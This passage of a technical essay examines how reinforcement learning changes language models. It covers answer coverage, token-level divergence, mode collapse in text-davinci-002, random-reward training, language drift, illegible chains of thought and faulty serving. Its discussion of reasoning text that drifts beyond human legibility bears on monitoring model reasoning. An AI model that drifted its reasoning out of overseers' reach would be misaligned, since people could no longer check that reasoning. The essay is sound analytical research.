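| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO | 1,144 | 48 | 112 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT | 1,206 | 101 | 50 |

Reinforcement learning lost more answers than it gained in every case, whereas SFT gained twice as many as it lost. ProRL gained 48 answers and lost 175, which is clearly a net loss. If gains and losses were equally likely, each count would usually be within about 15 of half the 223 changes. For OLMo-2's 187 changes, the usual range would be within about 13 of half. Its 83 gains and 104 losses are inside that range, so its results are compatible with no net change.

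Chance also moves individual answers across the threshold. An answer with a probability of 1 in 8,192 appears in only 63% of batches of 8,192 samples, so if the same model produced two batches, the answer would often appear in one and not the other. Chance probably explains some of the gains and losses in the table.

ProRL's low gains are less surprising given its starting model. That model had already learned from R1's traces, so its initial support included what R1's own reinforcement learning had found. About 10% of the answers OLMo-2 1B could reach after training were new, against 2% for ProRL. Reinforcement learning may add more when the starting model has had less exposure to worked reasoning, although Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

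Whether an answer was inside the base model's support matters less for detecting selection than how much its probability rose. Suppose the support threshold ε is 1 in 3,000. An answer that rises from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 2,000 counts as a gain, with a log ratio of only 0.7 nats. An answer that rises from 1 in 2,000 to certainty counts as kept, with a log ratio of 7.6 nats. The second change is much stronger evidence that training affected the output, even though the answer was already in the base model's support.

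### The case that reinforcement learning goes further

The researchers who developed ProRL are more optimistic. According to Wu and colleagues, they hold that shrinking coverage is typical of specialised domains in which the base model had already trained heavily, and that reinforcement learning can substantially expand reasoning elsewhere. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* reports that they also blame reinforcement learning runs that stop too early. The two groups overlap, since four of ProRL's eight authors also co-wrote Wu and colleagues' paper.

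The counts partly support them. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 39 answers outside mathematics and only 9 in it, and there were real gains on some of the puzzles that the ProRL team had singled out as hard for the base model, such as colouring a graph with 20 vertices. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for these gains. In some puzzles, the base model could already do the individual steps but rarely combined them correctly. In others, it had some ability but didn't follow the required answer format, so part of the gain was in formatting. However, ProRL-1.5B-v2 also lost 113 answers outside mathematics.

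A separate group has tried to change the algorithm so that it explores more. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, argue that the KL penalty holds the model to the reference distribution, because training multiplies a solution's base probability and a rare solution therefore tends to stay rare. They keep the penalty but change what it measures distance from. In place of the base model q, they use q multiplied by a guide function g, which gives extra weight to neglected outputs. The log ratio at the optimum becomes:

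log [p*(y) / q(y)] = r(y)/β + log g(y) − log Z

With an ordinary penalty and a reward of 0 or 1, the log ratio can't exceed 1/β, but the guide can push it higher. Lee and colleagues prove that a suitable guide can raise any given correct solution above the threshold ε, but choosing that guide requires knowing which solution to raise. In practice, they use signals that don't depend on the reward. One version favours tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and another favours points at which many continuations are plausible. They report that guided training improved both pass@1 and pass@256 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model under three different algorithms.

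A guide that favours surprising tokens should make improbable outputs more common, so a perplexity test would be more likely to detect this kind of training. But the test would detect the effect of the guide as well as that of the reward for correct answers. Lee and colleagues observe that surprisal mostly picks out rare wording, such as uncommon numerical expressions, rather than different lines of reasoning.

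The KL penalty is probably not the main obstacle to finding rare solutions. With β = 0.1, an answer that the base model gives once in 10,000 attempts would rise to 69% at the optimum. But training can reward the answer only after sampling it, and with 16 samples per visit to a problem, at least one would be correct on only 0.16% of visits. DAPO has no penalty, and it still lost more answers than it gained. The penalty may still do some harm that the optimum doesn't capture, because Yue and colleagues found that adding a weak one left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

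### Which tokens change

*Sparse but Critical* measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base and trained models' next-token distributions at every position in responses written by the trained model. This is the average KL divergence of each distribution from the midpoint between them. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for distributions with no tokens in common. More than 83% of positions showed almost no change under DAPO, and more than 98% under SimpleRL.

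The researchers mostly computed these divergences on truncated distributions, which kept only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 70%. Truncation can hide changes. If the base model gives one token a probability of 75% and the trained model gives it 99%, both truncated distributions contain only that token, so the divergence is zero even though the token's log ratio is 0.28 nats. The researchers repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions and again found near-zero divergence at the vast majority of positions, so the general pattern doesn't depend on truncation. Small divergences can still add up over a response thousands of tokens long.

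At the positions that changed substantially (a divergence above 0.1), the trained model's top token was usually already likely under the base model. It was among the base model's top three tokens more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did, and it also more often promoted tokens that were very improbable under the base model. The SFT model had been trained to imitate 42,000 reasoning traces distilled from R1. So if a tester finds several tokens with very low base probability in a response and knows nothing else about the model's training, imitation is a more likely explanation than reinforcement learning.

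The training recipe also affects which tokens become more likely. DAPO limits how far a single update can raise a token's probability, but its limit is 28% rather than the usual 20%. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with each limit, the higher one led to more promotions of tokens that were very unlikely under the base model.

Even if tokens that are improbable under the base model appear at few positions, a long response may contain several. Under DAPO, fewer than 17% of positions changed noticeably. If the trained model's first choice had a base probability below 0.01 at 5% of those positions, that would be up to 0.85% of all positions, or 34 tokens in a response of 4,000. The true number is lower, because the 5% applies only to the most changed positions. But the data would be consistent with a handful of these tokens in a typical long response, each with a surprisal of at least 4.6 nats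 under the base model.

### Swapping tokens between the models

The same researchers then tested whether the changed positions cause the gain in accuracy. The base model wrote a solution to a problem from AIME 2024 or AIME 2025, but the trained model supplied the next token whenever the two models' distributions differed by more than a chosen threshold. After a fixed number of these interventions, the base model finished the solution alone. In the reverse experiment, the trained model wrote the solution and the base model supplied the tokens at the points of disagreement.

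These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B. The counts leave out interventions in which both models happened to choose the same token:

| Recipe and problems | Main writer | Tokens swapped | Share of response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | Base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% → over 25% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | Trained | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | Base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% → over 44% |
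| DAPO, AIME 2024 | Trained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | Base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% → over 14% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | Trained | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% → under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | Base | 230 | 6.5% | 5% → over 33% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | Trained | 181 | 9.9% | 32% → under 4.5% |

On AIME 2024, swapping in 38 tokens from the SimpleRL model raised the base model to roughly the trained model's accuracy, and swapping 29 base-model tokens into the trained model's output erased the gain. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so no single token was decisive. On AIME 2025, 13 swaps raised the base model's accuracy slightly above the trained model's.

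Most of the swapped tokens were unremarkable. Many were near-synonyms, but they changed the rest of the solution. A tester looking for strange words would therefore miss most of the tokens through which reinforcement learning raised accuracy.

*Sparse but Critical* concludes that reinforcement learning steers the base model onto paths already accessible to it. The experiment supports this in the sense that the base model can continue well from the trained model's tokens. But the procedure uses the trained model at every step to decide where to intervene and what to write, so it doesn't measure how often the base model would have made all of those choices unaided.

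### From plausible tokens to plausible texts

A text can be implausible under the base model even if each of its tokens is plausible, because log ratios add up across tokens.

If the base model gave each of the 38 swapped tokens a probability of 20% and the trained model gave each one 60%, every token would be a reasonable choice for the base model, with a log ratio of only 1.1 nats. The log ratios would add up to 42 nats, which favours the trained model by about 10¹⁸ to 1. The probability that the base model would make all 38 choices is about 1 in 10²⁶.

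When accuracy rises from 8% to 25%, the log ratio for a correct answer alone is only about 1.1 nats, averaged over the problems. So the base model can reach the same answers without much difficulty and still be extremely unlikely to write the trained model's full text. Yue and colleagues' pass@k results are therefore compatible with log ratios of tens or hundreds of nats for whole texts.

The positions with almost no change can also add up. The KL divergence between two models over whole texts is the sum of the average divergences at each position, a standard result proved in the appendix of *Sparse but Critical*. If 3,600 positions each contribute 0.01 nats, they contribute 36 nats together. The appendix uses this result to show that the divergence between the mixture of two models and the model supplying the swapped tokens is at most the threshold multiplied by the number of positions left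 alone. (The proof uses KL divergence for the threshold, whereas the experiments used Jensen–Shannon.) The researchers expect the true figure to be far below this limit, because most positions left alone differ by much less than the threshold.

Wu and colleagues report perplexities for R1's reasoning traces on OlympiadBench problems that ProRL solved and its starting model didn't. The average was 1.41 under the starting model and 1.28 under ProRL. They call improvements like this modest and conclude that ProRL's new solutions came from the starting model's low-probability tail rather than from new kinds of reasoning. The improvement is small per token, about 0.1 nats, but a 1,000-token trace with these perplexities would have a log ratio of 97 nats between the two models. We can't tell from either number whether the reasoning was new in kind.

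Such large log ratios are consistent with the low perplexities that Yue and colleagues measured, as the earlier example with an entropy of 300 nats shows.

### How much selection the test would miss

These studies were designed to explain reinforcement learning rather than detect it, so the test's miss rate has to be inferred. That rate depends mostly on what the tester can measure.

If the two problems that Yue and colleagues examined are typical, a tester who has only the base model's probabilities would probably miss nearly all outputs like those of the SimpleRL model. The tester might catch a model trained with DAPO, because that model's entropy rose. Without knowing the training recipe, the tester can't tell how much weight to give a negative result.

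A tester who knows that the reward was for correct answers can ignore the wording and count right answers. In Yue and colleagues' GRPO run, success on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%. If every problem were equally hard, each answer would contribute 0.36 nats of evidence on average, and the tester would need about 19 answers to favour the trained model by 1,000 to 1. On new problems of the same kind, success rose less, from 10.2% to 28.3%, so each answer would contribute an average of 0.13 nats and the tester would need about 54. A single right answer would favour the trained model by only about 4 to 1 on the training problems and 3 to 1 on the new ones.

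With token probabilities from both models, one long response is often enough to tell which model wrote it. If the log ratio of its probability under the trained model to that under the base model is 42 nats, there is practically no chance that the base model wrote it. But the log ratio alone can't separate the few dozen tokens that raised accuracy from the thousands whose probabilities drifted slightly.

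### Larger models and longer training

The largest models in these studies have 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks are mathematics or programming problems in which the model responds once and is rewarded for a correct result. Developers of the most capable models train them for longer and on more varied tasks, including long sessions in which the model uses tools. Nobody outside those developers can repeat the measurements on these models without the base models.

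*Sparse but Critical* compares checkpoints from one DAPO run with the base model, using texts that the final checkpoint wrote. Divergence grew throughout training, fastest at the positions that changed most. A Qwen3-8B model trained for nearly twice as many steps as the paper's 7-billion-parameter model still differed from its base model at only a small share of positions. Longer training therefore seems to deepen the changes without necessarily spreading them over the whole text, at least at this scale.

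Harder tasks should matter more, because a correct answer that the base model rarely gives can have a much larger log ratio. Training may also go through many intermediate improvements before the model reaches such an answer. Yue and colleagues suggest that sessions with many steps of feedback could let models discover outputs their base models would never produce, but their experiments didn't include such sessions. Tasks unlike anything in the pretraining data may also make the model's language drift more, whether or not the reward favours the drift.

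Stronger starting models would have the opposite effect. A model first trained to imitate good reasoning traces will already solve many problems, so reinforcement learning adds less relative to that checkpoint. The net effect at the largest scales could be in either direction, so the 83% and 98% figures are not safe estimates for a model like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Repeating these studies exactly on such a model might still not detect a phrase like "code illusions". Perplexity averages over the whole response, and the analysis of improbable tokens covered only the trained model's most probable token at each position. If a model writes an odd phrase once in a thousand responses, and never as its most probable continuation, both measurements would be nearly the same with or without it. The finding that reinforcement-trained outputs are usually probable under the base model describes typical outputs,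 so it is very little evidence about where a rare, strange one came from.

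## Improbable outputs that were not selected for

Even when an output is improbable under the base model and an unusual prompt doesn't explain it, the cause may not be a criterion that favoured it. The trained model may have learned it by imitation, or training may have changed the model's language by accident. Sometimes the cause has nothing to do with training.

A tester who has the trained model's probabilities can compare them with the base model's. If the log ratio for an output is close to zero when the trained model runs correctly at a temperature of 1, training didn't make that output more likely. The tester should then look at the sampling settings, the software that runs the model, and how the output came to be noticed.

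### Imitation

If a company fine-tunes a model on support chats that all end with "Cheerio for now", the model will end its own chats that way. The phrase could have a log ratio of 12 nats even though nobody scored it. Imitation can raise the log ratio as high as the phrase's surprisal under the base model, whereas best-of-64 can't raise it above 4.16 nats.

Supervised fine-tuning also changes more tokens than reinforcement learning does, so the first explanation to check for an improbable phrase is that the model is imitating its fine-tuning data. The tester can search that data for the phrase, or measure how common the phrase was just before reinforcement learning began. Without the data or the checkpoints, it is easy to get the training history wrong, as happened with OpenAI's text-davinci-002.

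Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a researcher known as janus, compared text-davinci-002 with an older model, davinci. When janus asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same answer every time, often with more than 99% confidence in each token. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. When janus changed a sentence in the middle of an answer, text-davinci-002 often adapted briefly and then returned to the same ending.

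Janus wrongly attributed all this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trained to predict human ratings supplies the reward. OpenAI later described the method in its documentation as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus recalls discussing the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, none of whom corrected the mistake.

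The symptom here was that the answers were too regular. A single answer of "97" is unremarkable, since a model that picks evenly would give it about 1% of the time. But the chance that such a model would give the same number in all ten of ten answers is about 1 in 10¹⁸. A tester who scored each answer separately would have missed the problem.

People who attributed the narrowed outputs to reinforcement learning may have been mistaken, because imitation had caused the narrowing, or they may have been partly right. Keeping only the samples that labellers rated 7 out of 7 is itself selection, much like drawing outputs until one passes a threshold. The samples may also have reflected earlier reinforcement learning. According to a comment on the update, OpenAI's Jan Leike said they came from "a mix of previously trained models", with few if any from base models. He didn't specify how OpenAI had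 trained those models. If some had gone through RLHF and already favoured 97, fine-tuning would have reproduced that bias.

The ratings alone probably can't explain the preference for 97. If labellers give the top rating to a share w of samples, keeping only those samples makes any answer at most 1/w times as common. To raise "97" from 1% to 50%, the labellers would have had to reject at least 98% of samples and give "97" the top rating far more often than other numbers, which they had no obvious reason to do. So selection did shape text-davinci-002, but this number was probably not what was selected for.

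Another post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated the random-number test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and its answers did not concentrate on 97. The post infers that samples from RLHF models generally aren't narrowed in this way, so some other part of text-davinci-002's training was responsible. This inference is weak because text-davinci-003 came out later and can't have supplied the samples used to train text-davinci-002. One commenter found text-davinci-003's poetry much more uniform than text-davinci-002's. Other commenters pointed out that davinci was the wrong reference, since both newer models descended from a different base model, code-davinci-002.

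### Which training stage narrows outputs

With checkpoints from each training stage, researchers can measure what people had to guess about text-davinci-002. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*) studied three lines of 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 models that share one base model. The Think line learns from reasoning traces, the Instruct line learns to answer directly, and the RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The Think and Instruct lines also go through *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the preferred one.

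For each prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 outputs and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both of the longer lines, imitation accounts for most of the loss of diversity. The Think model's SFT data came from only two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the large drop occurred because those teachers' outputs lacked variety. The Instruct figures are harder to interpret because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT. Diversity had already fallen to 38% of the base level by then, and Instruct's SFT on broader data raised it to 62%. The −38 is therefore the net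 result of two rounds of imitation.

Selection contributed to these figures. DPO favours some responses over others, and it accounts for about a third of the Instruct line's total loss of diversity. Reinforcement learning also had a large effect on some tasks, removing 37% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct line on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. R1's reinforcement learning had already shaped part of what the Think model imitated.

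Some narrowing also happens because wrong answers disappear. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, 83% of the drop in variety remained on an instruction-following benchmark, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. Most of the variety lost on the programming problems was therefore in wrong answers.

A perplexity test could miss this kind of narrowing, because the words often became more varied while the content became less so. On creative writing prompts, the Think line's score for lexical variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The tester has to compare whole answers by meaning to detect this narrowing.

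### Random rewards

Reinforcement learning can also change a model when the reward favours nothing in particular. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Training with spurious rewards also increased the share of solutions written in Python-like code, which the model never ran, from 65% to over 90%. Similar rewards often failed to help Llama3 and OLMo2 models.

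Training with GRPO on random rewards has the form of selection, because responses still become more frequent when they score well. But since the scores are random, they are no higher on average for code than for prose, so the increase in code was not selected for.

Shao and colleagues attribute the increase to *clipping*, GRPO's usual limit of 20% on how far one update can raise a token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.85 never reaches the limit, because 1.2 times 0.85 is more than 1. Random rewards raise the probability of each response about as often as they lower it, and without the limit these changes would roughly cancel. The limit cuts off some of the increases for rare tokens but none for very common ones, so behaviours that were already common become more common.

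Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree about the cause. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, they derive a bound on the effect of clipping and argue that this effect is too small to teach the model anything, although clipping does lower entropy. They also report gains in Llama and QwQ models. In their account, random rewards do less damage to an accurate model because it produces few wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance.

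The benchmark may also explain the gain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, cites a test in which models were given 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had to reconstruct the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B succeeded on 54.6% of the problems and Llama3.1-8B on 3.8%. Qwen had evidently seen many of the problems before, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards prompt it to retrieve stored answers. The reported starting accuracy may also be wrong. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include *Spurious Rewards* in a list of papers whose accuracy figures they checked against official releases and standardised evaluations. If the starting figure was too low, the gain was smaller than it appeared.

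Contamination can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems with OLMo-2. In one experiment they took two checkpoints, one from the end of main pretraining and one from just after mid-training began. They trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of responses. When the earlier checkpoint had written the responses, it gained an average of 0.6 percentage points and the later checkpoint gained 4.5. When the later checkpoint had written them, the earlier one gained 2.9 and the later one 13.7. Since the responses and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the starting model.

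The later checkpoint started at 13.5% accuracy, and one of its 16 runs reached 80%. The average gain across all 16 was 4.5 points, so the other 15 must have gained only about 0.4 points on average. Someone who saw only the successful run would assume that its reward had favoured correct answers.

The result also depended on the prompt. Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens and trained a slightly later checkpoint on random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no evaluation exceeded 23% accuracy.

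A tester can check for this cause directly with a control run, repeating the training with random rewards and comparing how much the suspicious feature increases. If code reasoning rises as much under random rewards as under correct ones, the rise is not evidence that the reward favoured code. *Spurious Rewards* recommends such baselines as diagnostic controls. One control run isn't enough, given how much Mao and colleagues' runs varied.

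These experiments explain strange phrases less well than common habits. Code reasoning started at 65%, so its log ratio could not exceed 0.43 nats. If Shao and colleagues are right about clipping, random rewards should, on average, make rare phrases rarer.

### How a neutral phrase can spread

A reward for correct answers may put no optimisation pressure on the wording of the reasoning. For example, suppose a phrase has no effect on whether the answer is right and occurs in one of eight responses to a problem, two of which are correct. Under GRPO, a correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. The response with the phrase has a one in four chance of being correct, so its expected advantage is 0.25 × 1.73 − 0.75 × 0.58, which is zero. On average, training therefore makes the phrase neither more nor less likely.

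In any one run, the random changes to a phrase's probability won't cancel exactly. Suppose each update moves the phrase's log-probability by 0.05 nats, up or down at random. After 400 updates, it will typically have moved by 0.05 × √400 = 1 nat. If 10,000 phrases move independently in this way, the one that gains most will rise by nearly 4 nats and become almost 50 times as common. A reader who notices that phrase will find it hard to believe that it had no effect on the reward.

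The example overstates how much chance can explain, because training can only reinforce a phrase that appears in sampled responses. A phrase that the base model writes once in a million responses would rarely be sampled. Chance alone therefore explains moderately rare wording better than it explains extremely rare wording.

Chance is easier to recognise across several runs. If the same base model, data and reward produce an improbable phrase with only one of ten random seeds, the reward probably didn't favour the phrase strongly. If all ten runs produce it, chance is a poor explanation, although the phrase could still be a by-product of something the reward did favour.

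### Language drift

Sullivan and Koller argue that this freedom in the reasoning text is what allows models' language to become strange. They define *language drift* as a KL divergence from human language. Write h for the distribution of human reasoning and answers, p for the model, z for the reasoning and y for the answer. For one prompt, the drift is:

drift = Σ h(z, y) × log [h(z, y) / p(z, y)], summed over all reasoning texts and answers

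They then average this over prompts. Nobody knows h exactly, so it serves as a fixed reference point for proofs rather than something to compute.

Drift is averaged over human text, so it measures how improbable human writing has become for the model. It can be low even if the model often writes nonsense. A model that writes exactly like people half the time and gibberish the other half has a drift of at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because it still gives every human text at least half its original probability. A model that always writes clear English in one rigid style could have a drift of hundreds of nats. The narrowing of text-davinci-002 would count as drift by this definition.

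The proofs of the three theorems assume a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length. They also assume that every text has a probability above zero under both human language and the models, and that the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In the theorems, an RLVR run is any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, and an SFT run is any sequence of models whose average loss on the example distribution never rises.

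The first theorem states that drift under RLVR has no upper limit. The proof uses a hypothetical model that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. It mixes this model with the starting model and gradually increases the hypothetical model's share. The expected reward never falls, so the sequence counts as an RLVR run. When the starting model's share reaches one in a thousand, drift has risen by about ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and it keeps rising as that share shrinks.

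The proof shows that the reward permits strange reasoning, but not that training leads to it, since no real algorithm has to follow the path in the proof. A KL penalty would also limit the drift. At the penalised optimum, a reward between 0 and 1 can't lower any text's log-probability by more than 1/β nats, so drift can exceed the starting model's by at most that amount, or 10 nats when β = 0.1.

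The second theorem states that drift under SFT has a finite upper limit, because the model must keep matching a fixed set of examples at least as well as it did at the start. But the limit may be large, because it grows with the largest ratio of any text's probability in human language to its probability in the example distribution, and this ratio could be extremely high for long texts. Fine-tuning on sufficiently odd examples could therefore make a model's language very odd. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular SFT run may drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

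According to the third theorem, for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher maximum reward. They conclude that developers can't prevent drift without sacrificing performance. The proof relies on the answers, though, and not on the reasoning. Suppose people solve a problem 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly as people do but solves it 99.9% of the time. Its drift is:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001) = 0.37 nats

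The drift reaches 1.06 nats if the model's success rate rises to 99.9999%, and grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Every explanation the model writes could still be ordinary.

Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection. They argue that on a problem people usually get wrong, a model that kept human reasoning but gave right answers would be attaching right answers to wrong arguments, so its words would have changed meaning. That doesn't follow if a few people do solve the problem, because the model could write those people's correct, readable argument more often. The theorem doesn't show that keeping the reasoning legible must reduce reward, and Sullivan and Koller report no experiment on this point.

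### Whether reinforcement learning made small models harder to read

Their experiments address the narrower question of whether RLVR makes reasoning less legible than SFT does. They trained the three small base models described earlier on GSM8K, using DAPO for RLVR and worked solutions for SFT. To measure legibility, they cut each reasoning trace at ten points and asked three instruction-tuned models to guess the final answer from the part before the cut, without seeing the question. They then repeated the test with readers from the same family and training method, differing only in random seed.

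In the table, base accuracy counts a right answer whether or not the model stopped after it. The legibility columns give the area under the curve for RLVR minus SFT, so a negative number means the RLVR traces were harder to follow:

| Model | Base accuracy | After RLVR | After SFT | Legibility to outside readers | Legibility to sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
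| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Sullivan and Koller found that Llama and Gemma became less legible under RLVR than under SFT, even at similar accuracy, but Qwen did not. Their explanation is that Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, while Llama and Gemma had to discover new behaviour, and their language changed as they did so.

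The low scores between sibling runs suggest that each run drifted in its own direction. If the reward had favoured one way of writing, separate runs should have converged on it and become easier for each other to read. However, the RLVR versions of Llama and Gemma were also worse at mathematics than the SFT versions, so the scores may be low simply because the RLVR versions were worse at guessing answers.

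The comparison also doesn't include the base models' legibility, so the gap between SFT and RLVR doesn't show how much either one changed it. SFT taught the models to imitate clear, human-written solutions, so it may have made them easier to read while RLVR left their language largely unchanged. With only three models and one dataset, the link between novelty and drift is a plausible hypothesis with little support so far.

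The observed drift is mild compared with "code illusions". A reader can still follow a Llama model trained with RLVR when it works out the price of a dog's grooming but calls it "the total cost of the dog", or when it writes "2 - 25 = 23".

### Illegible reasoning and serving faults

If strange text is only a by-product, deleting it should usually not hurt performance. Jose (2025) tested this on larger models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. According to Sullivan and Koller's summary, removing the illegible parts of reasoning traces considerably lowered accuracy. They take this to suggest that the models were using text that people couldn't read.

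Jose's results for DeepSeek-R1 had a serious problem, however. R1's weights are public, and several companies run the model for paying users. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a writer known as nostalgebraist repeated the test with a different provider. R1 answered 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o graded how illegible the reasoning was, with higher scores for less legible text:

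| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Scores of 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Scores of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The gibberish almost disappeared. On the questions where Jose's traces had been least legible, the share of wrong answers also fell, from 78% to 48%. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nostalgebraist couldn't compare either provider with an official version. But the better accuracy suggests Novita was running the model correctly and something was wrong at Targon. Both appear to have used the same 8-bit compression, so compression alone doesn't explain the difference.

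A serving fault can produce text that is very improbable under the base model even though no training process favoured or encountered it. An easy check is to send the same prompts to another provider. When the weights are public, the tester can also run the trained model directly and measure how probable the strange text is under it. If the text is about as improbable under the correctly run trained model as under the base model, the fault is in the serving.

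In a reply, Jose accepted that faulty serving had probably contaminated the R1 results and that the paper doesn't support some of its claims. Jose still thinks models get some use out of illegible text, and that the results for Qwen models may depend less on the provider. In a further test with 100 samples for each of 100 questions, more legible reasoning was not much more accurate overall, but for many individual questions legibility correlated strongly with accuracy, either positively or negatively.

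Even if deleting strange text lowers accuracy, training may not have rewarded its strangeness. The deleted passage may contain an intermediate result that the model needs, which an ordinary sentence might have expressed just as well. Jose and nostalgebraist agree that illegible reasoning could be better than no reasoning but worse than legible reasoning. A test of whether strangeness itself helps would replace the passage with a plain version instead of deleting it.

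A phrase could also spread by accident and become useful later. A commenter on *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* suggests that models incidentally learn to use gibberish they already produce. If so, experiments at different stages of training would give contradictory results, because deleting the gibberish would reduce accuracy only after the model had learned to use it. The reward would still not have caused the gibberish to appear in the first place.

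There is some evidence that training a model to reason more legibly can make it perform worse. When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, which made it more readable but slightly lowered performance. This may mean that switching between English and Chinese was useful, or only that the second objective interfered with the first.

The evidence that models sometimes depend on odd text is suggestive, but the R1 results are now weak evidence for it. Sullivan and Koller's experiments are cleaner because they controlled the training, and the models in them also depended on their reasoning. Replacing a Llama RLVR model's reasoning with reasoning from another problem reduced the probability of its original answer by about 0.6 to 0.7. So a model can rely on its reasoning text even when the reward never scored how that text was written.

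### Sampling temperature

A high sampling temperature can also produce nonsense without any fault in the model. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus raised the temperature of text-davinci-002 to see whether its answers would become more varied. The answers changed little at 1.4. At 1.9, they began with the usual template but quickly turned into "word salad".

Suppose a model gives one sensible token a probability of 99.99% and divides the remaining 0.01% equally among 10,000 unsuitable ones. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The unsuitable tokens then have a combined probability of 1.9% at a temperature of 1.4 and 38% at 1.9. Each was negligible alone, but together they soon disrupt the text, and the tokens that follow a strange one have to continue from it.

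Lowering the temperature to 1 and sampling again is usually enough to test whether a high temperature produced the strange text. If the text disappears, temperature was the likely cause. An observer with only a saved transcript has to find out what the sampling settings were.

### Transcripts that people pick out

Most people see strange outputs because someone thought them worth sharing. If a model writes a certain phrase once in 100,000 responses, the phrase will appear about ten times in a million responses, and a few screenshots can make it look common. Sharing the strangest output one has seen is a form of best-of-n selection. Choosing one output from a million can produce a log ratio of up to 13.8 nats relative to the model's normal output distribution, without any change to the model.

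A striking output may also be common in models that nobody has examined as closely. Janus noticed that text-davinci-002 kept ending one story too early, with the narrator, a lawyer hired by Google's chatbot LaMDA, walking out just as the plot was getting started. Stories like this were unlikely to be in the fine-tuning data, so janus took the repeated ending as a sign that training had changed the model in some general way. But when *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* gave the older davinci the start of the same story, someone left in six of ten completions, and three others got stuck in repetition. The ending was therefore much less distinctive than it had seemed, although the sampling temperature was only 0.3, which makes a model's most likely endings more frequent, and davinci wasn't the newer model's base.

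The remedy is again to count occurrences in a fresh batch of outputs, this time from a comparison model as well. No one has published such a count for "code illusions," but Sullivan and Koller reprint a passage from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that contains the similar line "Ear illusions." We may see odd words because people share odd transcripts, but they would be unlikely to keep finding the same word unless the models used it unusually often.

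## Working out what was selected for

A tester who has ruled out imitation, sampling settings and serving faults may be confident that reinforcement learning made a feature more common, but it is harder to tell whether the reward favoured that feature. With probabilities from both the base model and the trained model, the tester can try to infer what reward would have produced the log ratios.

### Reading the reward from log ratios

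At the optimum of training with a KL penalty, a text's log ratio is r(y)/β − log Z, as shown earlier. Solving for the reward gives:

r(y) = β × log [p(y) / q(y)] + β × log Z

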